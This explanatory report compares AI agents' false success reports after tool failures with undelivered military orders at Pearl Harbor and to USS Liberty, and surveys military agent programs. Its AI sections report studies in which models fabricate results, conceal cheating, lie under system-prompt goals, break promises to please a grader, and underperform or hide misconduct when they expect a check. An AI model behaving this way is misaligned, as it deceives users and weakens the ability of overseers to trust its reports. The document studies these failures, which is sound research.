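A model that receives an error code has the information that its tool failed. If the browsing test broke its tools in the same way as the training tasks, missing information can't explain most of o3's 61%. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost never dishonest about declared errors.

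The drop from o3 to GPT-5 fits the training explanation, but the two models also differed in other ways. The tests resembled the situations in which OpenAI had trained GPT-5, so the improvement could be narrower than it appears in the table. In the coding test, GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of the 11 types of obstacle.

### The models of late 2026

OpenAI has kept testing for this behaviour. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added two behaviours to its tests, including using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two tests directly relevant to false success.

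The coding test counts misleading statements in the final message, including false reports of completed actions, checks or work still going on in the background. OpenAI chose the test's tasks to provoke such statements. In the other test, the model gets a question that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message, even if its answer is correct.

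The card compares the models' failure rates at their highest reasoning setting:

| Newer model | Older model | Older model's coding rate, as a multiple of the newer one's | Same for the search test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | nearly 8 | nearly 16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | more than 3 | nearly 3 |

The last two rows come from slightly updated versions of the tests, so they don't prove that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra. The multiples also imply that Astra failed at most about 25% of the time in the coding test and 10% in the search test, because GPT-5.6 Sol can't have failed more than 100% of the time.

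OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent such behaviour. The tests therefore measure how the model behaves without those instructions, and the rates in products may be lower.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal hallucination benchmark. The benchmark appears to test for misleading claims about what the model can do, rather than what it has done.

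Tasks from everyday work are better evidence of ordinary behaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new last turn from the conversation before it. Another model simulated the tools, and a monitor labelled the results. It flagged low or moderate misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These figures include overclaiming success but also other kinds of misbehaviour, so they aren't rates of false success. Flags for deception and for concealed uncertainty were also less common for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

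Anthropic's models have improved similarly on a related measure. Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the consultancy Digital Applied's reading of Anthropic's system card for those models.

Carelessness seems to have persisted. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the same card, describes what Anthropic found in 886 sessions of everyday internal use. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Skipping an easy check is careless, but presenting a guess as a fact could be careless or deceptive, depending on whether the model had registered that it was guessing.

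### What visible reasoning adds

The most direct way to tell carelessness from deception is to have a monitor compare a model's written reasoning with its final message. OpenAI notes that honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish from some kinds of strategic misbehaviour when a monitor has access only to the model's actions.

OpenAI ran such a monitor on conversations representative of real use, and it flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate set of labelled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If deception is rarer in real use than in that set, a larger share of the flags in real use would be false alarms. The deception category also included minor faults, such as deciding not to cite sources when the instructions required it.

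There is clearer evidence that some models leave out information they have. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or omitted cheating in its summaries for users, while its reasoning described the same strategies as cheating, so a lack of information can't explain those summaries. Forkast also cites a case from OpenAI's system card in which the model changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, though that work hadn't been done.

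Instructions can also lead a model to give information that it knows is false. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which the system prompt gave the model a goal and the model then had to report a value. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, compared a mild version of the goal with one that added a strong push to pursue it:

| Model | False value, mild goal | False value, strong goal | Kept to it when audited, strong goal |
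|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 3% | 21% | 18% |
| GPT-5, helpful-only version | 93% | 99% | 99% |

When GPT-5 reported a false value under the strong goal, it had usually reasoned explicitly that the goal took priority. So a prompt can give the model a reason to lie, as well as omit a way to report failure. The helpful-only version, which lacks the usual safety training, lied almost every time, so safety training seems to prevent much of this behaviour.

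Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because, in some cases, it more often followed system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

Reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence than an admission of cheating, because a model can act on something it never writes down. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. The monitor for the 54,218 Codex tasks relied on that reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect rather than less common. This problem affects the coding and search tests less because they score the final message.

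### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

A more direct test of the training explanation is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its honesty changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

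The researchers used several versions of o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained the model further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that presented a claim about what its grader wanted as true. Stating the claim in a prompt might not have worked, because the model could have disbelieved it or recognised a test.

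Changing a single belief would leave the result unclear. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts that style, it may simply have inferred that users like it too. The documents therefore set the grader against another party, such as OpenAI's leadership. The researchers trained two copies of each version on opposite claims and measured the gap:

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

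- R is the share of runs in which the model shows behaviour f
- G is the grader
- D is the opposing party, such as the developer.

A positive gap means the model favoured the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy favoured.

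The documents about honesty described tasks that a restriction made impossible to complete properly. One set claimed that the grader rewarded secretly breaking the restriction to finish the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted an honest admission of failure. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test that followed, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but needed that tool to finish the task.

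| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage covers about 300 runs. The late version often made the choice explicit in its reasoning, so the broken promises weren't oversights. In a second test, the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small early in training and large later.

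The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the late version broke the promise at nearly the same 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion barely changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise far more often. So by default, the late version acted much as if the grader rewarded completion.

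This supports the training explanation, including its claim that a model can learn a strategy and not only a habit, but it is weaker evidence about status reports. In the promise test, the model dishonestly used a forbidden tool but completed the task, so "done" would have been true. The falsified reports are closer to false success, though a threat prompted them rather than a broken tool. The results also come from unreleased versions of a model that is now far behind the best, so they can't show how often newer agents make false reports for this reason.

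Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can cheat without thinking about a grader. For example, it may have learned to automatically mark difficult tests as skipped. A model might learn to announce success in the same way, in which case changing its beliefs about the grader might not affect the habit.

The researchers' other tests suggest that reading a model's reasoning would miss some reward-seeking. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

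### When the model expects a check

If a model conceals failures strategically, its behaviour should depend on whether it expects someone to look. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of December 2026, shows some sign of this. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%.

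This quick test of a single added line measured cheating rather than false reports, but Fable 5.2 also misreported its work. It claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences affected what the code did. The account was convincing enough that peralice at first thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged the model. It is hard to say whether these claims were careless or deceptive without seeing the model's reasoning.

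Expecting a check can lead a model to hide its cheating better instead of making it more honest. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Models that behave differently when they suspect a test also make the laboratories' low rates harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers looked for such suspicion with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, they found signs that suspicion had influenced a choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made those choices better or worse, as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation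 awareness*.

Apollo had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 50.6% of samples from Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

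A more direct test of false success reports would give all agents the same broken tool but tell only half of them that someone would compare their final report with the records. If those agents made fewer false reports than the others, without making extra checks, not knowing that the tool had failed would be a poor explanation for the false reports.

### Whether intent matters

The reason a report is false may seem irrelevant to the person who relies on it. Outpost B has no orders at 18:00 whether the agent was misled, didn't check or lied. In all three cases, a program that the agent can't influence can also catch the falsehood by checking B's inbox before anyone acts on the report.

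But such a program can't check everything, and the right remedy for the remaining false reports depends on their cause. Clearer error messages help an agent that was mistaken. A careless agent may already have the message, so its harness should require a check before the agent can finish. Neither remedy would correct an agent that knows the order failed and conceals it. An extra field for "unknown" outcomes wouldn't help much either, because the agent could leave it blank.

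An agent that conceals failures needs different training from one that makes mistakes, and that training can go wrong. If a grader penalises only the false claims it catches, a model may learn which false claims the grader misses. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change a model's beliefs about what is rewarded without changing what it prefers. Rewarding honest admissions of failure, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, still requires a grader that can tell when a task was impossible. Otherwise, the model could earn the reward by giving up on tasks it could have done.

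Intent also affects how far a buyer can trust a test result. An agent that overlooks timeouts in a test will probably overlook them in similar work afterwards, so its measured rate of false reports is a reasonable guide to later performance. But an agent that reports honestly because it suspects it is being tested may be less honest in use. An armed force that tested such an agent on a training network could underestimate how often the agent would make false reports in the field.

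## Military messages sent but not received

A military headquarters can send an order, get an acknowledgment and still wrongly believe that the unit has it. Official investigators traced two such failures in detail, one from 1941 and one from 1967.

### Degraded communications

Communications are degraded when links are jammed, intermittent, slow or cut. Messages or replies may then arrive late or be lost, and the cause determines what the sender can notice.

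Jamming is the deliberate transmission of a signal that drowns out others on the same frequency at the receiver. A jammer near outpost C can stop C from hearing an order while the headquarters' own radio shows a normal transmission. A jammer near the headquarters can stop it from hearing C's reply, even though C heard the order.

Some military links are built to resist jamming. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014) describes Link 16, which US and NATO forces use to exchange tactical data. Its terminals keep changing frequency and share 128 time slots per second. But they need line of sight to each other, so a hill can block the signal even when nobody is jamming it.

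Flat ground and open sea also limit range, because the earth curves. A standard approximation for the distance d, in kilometres, at which two antennas can reach each other is:

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in metres. Two vehicles with four-metre antennas can reach each other from up to about 16 kilometres apart. An aircraft at 10,000 metres can reach either of them from up to about 420 kilometres away, so forces often use aircraft as relays.

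Each relay adds another link that can fail. If a message must cross six links and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, it arrives 74% of the time (0.95⁶). If the fifth link fails, four relays have still received the message and can truthfully acknowledge it.

A military network can deliver an order too late even if it loses no messages. Message centres sort messages by precedence, and in 1967 the US levels were flash, immediate, priority and routine. A centre sends the highest level first, and sends messages within each level in order of arrival. When many senders label their messages "immediate", an urgent order with that label has to wait behind all those that arrived earlier.

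### Radio silence

Sometimes a unit can receive an order but must not reply, because transmitting could reveal its position. Navies handle this with a fleet broadcast, in which a shore station transmits messages for many ships and each ship picks out its own. The messages are numbered, so a ship can tell when it has missed one and ask for a repeat once it may transmit. However, it cannot detect a message that the station never broadcast.

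In the formula for unanswered requests, q is the chance that the network loses a request and r is the chance that it loses the reply. A unit that must not answer never sends a reply, so r is effectively 1 and the chance that the order arrived is 1 − q. If q is 0.1, the headquarters can be 90% confident that C heard the order, and an hour of silence doesn't change that.

If extra copies would do no harm, the headquarters can repeat the order to make it more likely that C hears it. The accurate report is still that it sent the order several times and can't confirm receipt. It might get evidence of receipt another way, such as from an aircraft that sees C move, but a unit ordered to wait until 18:00 would give no sign before then.

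### What each acknowledgment shows

"Acknowledged" can mean at least six different things:

| Acknowledgment | What it shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handed to the radio | The sender's own equipment accepted the message | Nobody hears the transmission |
| Received by the next relay | One link worked | The relay delays, loses or misdirects the message |
| Delivered to the terminal | The recipient's equipment has the message | Nobody looks at it |
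| Opened by a person | Someone displayed it | That person misunderstands it or can't act on it |
| Will comply | The recipient understands and intends to act | Something prevents the action |
| Done | The recipient reports having acted | The report is wrong |

Each acknowledgment usually implies the ones above it in the table, but never the ones below. To find out whether the outposts had moved, the staff officer would need the last kind, "done". Even that is only a claim from someone at the receiving end and can be a false success report, so a careful headquarters would check it against independent evidence, such as a position fix.

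Voice radio has separate words for some of these steps. The CCEB, a communications board of five allied countries including the United States and Britain, sets out radiotelephone procedure in its manual *ACP 125(G)*. ROGER means that the operator received the last transmission satisfactorily. WILCO means that the operator received the message, understands it and will comply. Only the addressee may use WILCO, so a relay operator can confirm receipt but can't promise that the addressee will carry out the order. For radio silence, DO NOT ANSWER tells the stations called not to acknowledge the message.

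### Acknowledgments in the written standards

US forces make similar distinctions in digital messages. The Department of Defense's *Connectionless Data Transfer Application Layer Standard* (MIL-STD-2045-47001, current edition 2021) sets out how tactical devices and command systems exchange data. "Connectionless" means that a device can send a message without first setting up a session with the receiver, so the sender has to request any acknowledgment.

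An earlier edition from the Department of Defense (2005), revision D, is openly available and was written for channels with limited bandwidth. Its message header lets the sender separately request an acknowledgment from the receiving machine, an acknowledgment from the operator, and a reply from the operator. The receiver can answer with one of six codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Machine receipt | The receiving system has the message, though perhaps nobody has seen it |
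| CANTPRO | The system received the message but cannot process it |
| Operator acknowledge | A person has acknowledged the message |
| WILCO | The recipient will comply |
| HAVCO | The recipient has complied |
| CANTCO | The recipient cannot comply |

The two negative codes require different responses. After CANTPRO, the sender may need to correct the message and send it again. Resending wouldn't help after CANTCO, because the recipient has understood the order but can't carry it out. A system that reduced all six codes to "acknowledged: true" would hide both problems.

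Link 16 has similar receipt and compliance replies. A terminal can return a machine receipt automatically, while an operator answers with a code such as WILCO or CANTCO. The exact rules are in the MIL-STD-6016 series, whose distribution is restricted, and Northrop Grumman's public guide gives only an overview.

Formal military messages, such as orders between headquarters, use a different system, which NATO specifies in STANAG 4406. An allied publication, ACP 123, contains the same specification. Both extend X.400, an international email standard. In X.400, a delivery report shows that the message reached the recipient's mail software or mailbox. A receipt notification comes from the recipient's side and shows that the recipient has received the message, although software can generate it automatically. Neither commits the recipient to act.

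*RFC 6477* (Melnikov and Lunt, 2012) translated much of this military system into header fields for ordinary internet email. None of its 14 fields records that a recipient will comply or has complied, so that information has to go in the text of a reply.

One of the fields holds subject codes that the receiving organisation uses to distribute the message internally after delivery, so an order can be "delivered" to a headquarters before it reaches the officer who needs it. Another field gives a time, which may be either when an officer released the message or when someone submitted it for transmission. In 1967, confusion between times like these made it harder to tell how long an order had been waiting.

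### The warning to Hawaii, 1941

On the morning of 7 December 1941, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, wrote a warning to the Army's outpost commanders, including General Walter Short in Hawaii. He wrote that Japan was about to deliver what amounted to an ultimatum at 1 p.m. Washington time, and that the commanders were to be on the alert.

A 1945 news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, summarises a memorandum by the former head of Army intelligence. Colonel Bratton had instructions to send the warning by the fastest means. The message centre told Marshall's headquarters that it would arrive in half an hour. But the Army's radio link to Hawaii wasn't working, so the centre sent it through commercial companies.

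According to another press report, *Marshall questioned on Pearl Harbor final warning delay* (1945), Western Union carried the message to San Francisco and RCA sent it by radio to Honolulu. Marshall testified that he learned of this route only later. Admiral Stark, the head of the Navy, told Marshall that the admiral had offered to send the warning through naval communications and that Marshall had declined.

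The congressional committee that investigated the attack published these times in 1946:

| Hawaii time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:31 a.m. | The Army's message centre in Washington had the warning |
| 6:47 a.m. | The centre finished passing it to Western Union |
| 7:33 a.m. | RCA's office in Honolulu received it |
| 7:55 a.m. | The Japanese attack began |
| 11:45 a.m. | A messenger delivered it to the Army's signal office |
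| 2:58 p.m. | Short's headquarters received the decoded text |

Officials in Washington expected the warning to reach Short in about half an hour. The companies' records would have shown that it was in Honolulu by 7:33, 22 minutes before the attack, but it was still in code at a commercial telegraph office, and nobody under Short's command had seen it.

Faster delivery from RCA would probably not have changed much, because the Army would have had only 22 minutes to collect the message, decode it and act. If the half-hour estimate had been right, Short would have had a little under an hour to decode the message and act. Marshall had also warned the commanders on 27 November that talks with Japan seemed close to failing, so the late message doesn't explain the whole surprise. But it does show how people can mistakenly apply an estimate for one route to another. Marshall's headquarters received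 the estimate without being told that the message would go through two companies and a messenger.

### The orders to USS Liberty, 1967

USS Liberty, a US Navy ship that intercepted radio signals, was on its way to the eastern Mediterranean when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours on 5 June 1967. The US Sixth Fleet ordered its own ships to stay at least 100 nautical miles from the coasts of the countries at war. Liberty didn't join the fleet's command until 7 June, and nobody then extended the order to it. Its existing instructions allowed it to sail within 12.5 miles of Egypt and 6.5 miles of Israel.

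That evening, the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington decided to move the ship away. None of their orders had moved it by 12:10 on 8 June, when Israeli aircraft and then torpedo boats attacked it. (All times for this case are Greenwich Mean Time.) The attack, which Israel described as a mistake, killed 34 of the crew.

Three official accounts trace the orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Report of the JCS Fact Finding Team* (1967) dates from the same month. A House of Representatives subcommittee published its findings in 1971, and *Remember the Liberty*, from the US signals intelligence agency (NSA), reprints them. *Attack on a Sigint Collector, the U.S.S. Liberty* (Gerhard and Millington, 1981) is the NSA's own history. The three accounts differ on some times but agree on most of the route the orders took.

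An order normally went from the Joint Chiefs to the US European Command in Stuttgart, then to the Navy's European headquarters in London, then to the Sixth Fleet and finally to the ship.

#### The telephone order

At 23:50 on 7 June, Major Breedlove, a watch officer for the Joint Chiefs, telephoned London and asked for the ship to be moved 100 miles from the coasts. He bypassed Stuttgart to save time. The duty officer in London promised to pass the order on at once and had a message ready eleven minutes later.

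A senior officer then held the message back. London accepted spoken orders to move ships only from a general or an admiral, or with proof of a written order, such as its date-time group (the six digits and letter that identify a military message). The Joint Chiefs had not yet released the written order, so it had no date-time group.

At 00:30, London asked Stuttgart to get one. At about the same time, Breedlove told another officer in Stuttgart that London had promised to act. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found that both duty officers in Stuttgart then assumed there was nothing more to do. Nearly three hours later, London called again to ask what Stuttgart was doing about the order, and the officer who answered asked what London was doing about it.

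Breedlove's statement was accurate, since London had promised to act, but his listeners took the promise as evidence that the action was under way. The rule in London protected ships from unauthorised orders but gave staff no quick way to verify a genuine order. Staff there said that neither a secure telephone line nor an authentication code would have been enough. The investigators recommended that the commands clarify who could give spoken orders and, if necessary, set up a system for authenticating them.

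#### The written orders

The Joint Chiefs also sent two written orders, with copies addressed to Liberty. The first, from 22:30, required the ship to stay at least 20 miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel. It had only "priority" precedence, and the Pentagon's message centre didn't transmit the ship's copy until 13:15 the next day, an hour after the attack began.

The 100-mile order replaced it at 01:10 and had "immediate" precedence. The ship's copy left the Pentagon at 03:50 and went to the Philippines, because a clerk had seen a naval task force among the addressees and assumed it was in the Pacific, where most such messages went. Staff there spotted the mistake and sent the message on towards Morocco within an hour. But that route led back through the Pentagon, where staff misread the routing code and sent the message to the NSA in Maryland, which filed it. A diagram in the Joint Chiefs'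 report labels the NSA's terminal a dead end, which could not relay messages over the general network.

Each correction in this sequence was reasonable on its own. The staff in the Philippines could truthfully have recorded that they had found and fixed the error, and they had no reason to check again.

#### The fleet's order to the ship

London finally reached the Sixth Fleet at about 04:10, over a teletype circuit that Liberty wasn't connected to. Atmospheric conditions were poor, and the duty officer in London had to send the order three times before the fleet acknowledged it, some time between 04:40 and 04:55.

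The fleet had its own order to the ship ready by 06:30, but the officer who had to release it was helping to prepare a press conference to rebut claims that the fleet had helped Israel. He released the order at about 09:17. It then waited behind one flash-precedence and seven immediate-precedence messages and left the flagship at 10:35.

The order went to a naval station in Morocco. Liberty had announced on 2 June that it would listen to the broadcast from Asmara, in what is now Eritrea, from 7 June, but the fleet's routing clerk didn't know this. The station in Morocco passed the order to the Army's station in Asmara, which had it by 12:00, ten minutes before the attack. The Army station was within a mile of the Navy's, but it sent the order to Greece by mistake. Greece sent it back, and the Navy finally broadcast it to the ship at 15:25.

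Many of the people involved could have made a true report of success:

| Who | A true report | What it would have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs' watch officer | London has promised to act | London was waiting for proof |
| Pentagon message centre | The ship's copy has gone | It had gone to the Philippines |
| Station in the Philippines | We have corrected the routing | The Pentagon would misdirect it again |
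| London | The fleet has acknowledged the order | The fleet had not told the ship |
| Fleet flagship | We have transmitted the order | Liberty was listening to another station |
| Army station in Asmara | We have received the order | It was about to go to Greece |
| Navy station in Asmara | The order is on the broadcast | The attack had begun three hours earlier |

The Department of Defense's *Chronology Events* judges it extremely unlikely that Liberty could have received the 100-mile order and acted on it in time. That seems right given how the message system worked that night, but the ship could have complied if the order had arrived sooner. Accounts place it between 13 and about 25 miles from the coastal town of El Arish when the attack began. At its top speed of 18 knots, it could have moved out to 100 miles in four to five hours, so an order received by 07:00, two hours after the Sixth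 Fleet acknowledged it, would have been early enough.

#### An order that pointed to another order

One message may have reached Liberty in time but been useless. At 06:25, Stuttgart sent London written confirmation of its telephone instructions, with a copy for the ship. To be safe, Stuttgart's message centre used two routes. A relay station in Germany lost the message on one route, but it reached London and the fleet by the other.

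The investigations disagree about when the ship's copy went out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that it went out on the Asmara broadcast at 10:59, more than an hour before the attack, but couldn't confirm that Liberty received it because the ship's communications records had not survived. The House findings reprinted by the NSA give 16:46, which would have been far too late. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Attack on USS Liberty (AGTR-5)* supports the earlier time because it describes the ship receiving a message of this kind just before the attack.

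The confirmation only gave instructions to act on the Joint Chiefs' order, which the ship had never received, and didn't mention 100 miles. If the earlier time is right, Liberty's crew could have read the message and truthfully acknowledged it without learning that the ship was supposed to move.

The fleet had a milder form of the same problem. The 100-mile order cited the earlier 20-mile order, which the fleet didn't have, so the fleet's duty officer asked London for a copy. London then had to find the 20-mile order, although it was no longer in force.

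#### Why the silence raised no alarm

Liberty had to interrupt its listening to transmit, so on 2 June it warned its commanders that its position reports might be late. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the warning seemed to have "lulled all echelons into accepting non-receipt of position reports." The commanders had an innocent explanation for hearing nothing, much as they would have had if the ship had been under full radio silence.

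They were also wrong about where it was. Liberty had sailed faster than planned and was almost a day ahead of schedule. Other traffic delayed its reports for 3 to 6 June, and staff mistakenly filed two of them instead of delivering them. The report for the morning of 7 June took more than 15 hours to reach the Sixth Fleet.

The network was overloaded. Traffic at communications stations in the Mediterranean had almost doubled in the week before the attack. Between 5 and 10 June, the London headquarters received 610 messages from a US service that monitored foreign broadcasts, and more than half were marked "immediate" or "flash". Senders had raised the precedence of their messages to get them through faster. Some messages were also very long, including a 46-page order to 81 addressees.

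The ship itself had good reception, and on 6 June only 14 of about 1,000 broadcast messages needed repeating. A test of the broadcast link to the ship would have shown it working about 99% of the time, but the orders to move were delayed or misdirected before they reached that link.

Some commands assigned the date-time group when an officer released a message, some when the message centre received it, and others just before transmission, so two messages with the same date-time group could have been waiting for different lengths of time.

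### True at every step

In both cases, what the senders believed, what the records showed and what was true had come apart:

| | Hawaii, 1941 | USS Liberty, 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| What the senders believed | The warning would arrive in about half an hour | Another headquarters was passing on the order |
| What the records showed before the attack | The warning had reached Honolulu | Washington had issued the order and the fleet had acknowledged it |
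| What was true when the attack began | Short's command had not received the warning | The ship had no usable order to move |

This could happen without anyone lying, because each acknowledgment described only one step and people earlier in the chain treated it as evidence about the whole route. As the end-to-end argument would predict, only the recipient could confirm that the order had arrived and made sense.

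An order works only if it comes from someone with the authority to give it, reaches the right recipient, is understandable, and arrives early enough to act on. The Liberty messages failed in each of these ways. The telephone order stalled over authority, and the ship's copy of the 100-mile order went to the wrong places. Stuttgart's confirmation didn't contain the instruction, and the fleet's own order came too late. A postcondition that checked only for receipt would have missed the last two failures.

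Asking for an acknowledgment wasn't enough either. The fleet's 09:17 order asked Liberty to acknowledge, but nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone had set a deadline after which silence would count as a failure. The fleet already had a warning, because the ship hadn't acknowledged instructions sent on the night of 6 June, which also required a reply. The fleet began tracing that message, but the trace was still unfinished when the attack began, about 36 hours after the message was sent.

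Voice radio would have been a faster way to check that the order had arrived. The House subcommittee noted that the fleet's commander could have used it to give the order but used the ordinary message system instead. During the attack, Liberty called for help on a voice circuit. Gerhard and Millington describe loud jamming on every frequency the crew tried, but the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga still heard the call and passed it on.

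## AI agents as senders on degraded military networks

Clerks and officers relayed the messages to Hawaii and USS Liberty. As of late 2026, armed forces are giving some headquarters work to AI agents, but the systems that come closest to sending orders are still in development.

### What military agents do

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, searches and advises. According to the Department of War, its agents give commanders options within seconds but don't select or strike targets. The network builds on Palantir's software for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. Three regional commands are partners in the project.

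Such a system could make a false success report without sending anything. If one sensor's feed is down and a query to it returns an empty list, an agent might tell a commander that it checked every source and found no movement, much as the calendar agent mistook a failed lookup for a free afternoon.

Many of the Pentagon's other agents probably do office work. The department's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2026) reported that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, within six months. That is well above the 100,000 that Harper reported. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) describes agents for routine jobs, starting on unclassified networks. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence official acknowledges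 that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

Army Cyber Command's agents also act on the Army's live network. Lawrence reported that the command first trained them in an isolated test environment. Human operators check an agent's work and retrain it before it starts the next task. The command plans to loosen its restrictions gradually, which could make people rely more on the agents' own reports.

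The clearest example of a system meant to give orders is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit offered companies up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's speech or text into instructions for groups of drones and other uncrewed vehicles (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gives "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" as a typical command.

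The guidance for companies addresses false success almost directly by requiring the Orchestrator to work over intermittent connections and to give operators a realistic picture of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". The competition was still unfinished on 19 November, and Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) said the results would come out when it ended.

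Competing designs give language models different amounts of responsibility. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. It could translate a command perfectly even if no drone ever received it. Scout AI advertises an agent that reads tool definitions and writes instructions for each vehicle, so the agent gives orders through its tool calls.

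Davidovic (2026) notes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that Anduril's Lattice software can already assign tasks to vehicles and weapons, but finds no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its core.

Davidovic also describes how an agent that combines battlefield data could task another sensor on its own if the first sensor's data looked poor. An advisory system that did this would also be sending instructions, and a lost instruction could leave a gap in its advice.

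The Pentagon wants to expand its use of such machines quickly. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for the military's drone efforts should reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027.

### Planning for broken links

Daniels's advice to presume poor or no connectivity appeared in a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Opponents can jam radios, attack networks and disable satellites to cut forces off from each other. AI could help by keeping track of targets after a vehicle loses contact with its operator, or by piecing together incomplete information. But Daniels warns that the technology has advanced faster than the rules on who controls it, the methods for testing it and the training of its users.

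This is a planning assumption, not a measured forecast. It makes sense even if most links work, because a force that has prepared to lose its links can still use them when they are available. Links can also fail without enemy action. *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments* (Chan, Santry and Hawkins) also lists environmental and systemic causes, and the orders to USS Liberty went astray without any jamming.

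A broken link can also cut an agent off from its model, which often runs in a distant data centre. According to the Orchestrator guidance, the software may eventually have to run without cloud access. A model small enough to run on a vehicle's computer would probably be weaker than the best models. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, the smallest model fabricated most often.

Daniels recommends testing AI under battlefield conditions that its training did not include. For an agent that sends orders, those tests should include lost replies and compare the agent's final report with what each unit received.

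### Comparing a tool call with an order

Whether the evidence on failed tool calls applies to undelivered orders depends on several premises:

| Premise | Ordinary tool call | Order on a degraded network |
|---|---|---|
| The sender learns the outcome from what comes back | True | True |
| A lost reply can look like a lost request | True | True |
| A relay may report only its own step | True | True |
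| Part of a task can succeed | True | True |
| The sender can check the result | Usually | Perhaps not, if the check needs the broken link |
| Checking does no harm | Usually | False if it breaks radio silence |
| Failures happen by accident | Usually | An enemy may choose them |
| The reply is genuine | Usually | An enemy may forge it |

The first four premises hold in both cases, and they are enough to show that neither silence nor a gateway's "accepted" proves that outpost C has received its order. The other four affect which remedies work, so one that suits a billing service may fail on a battlefield.

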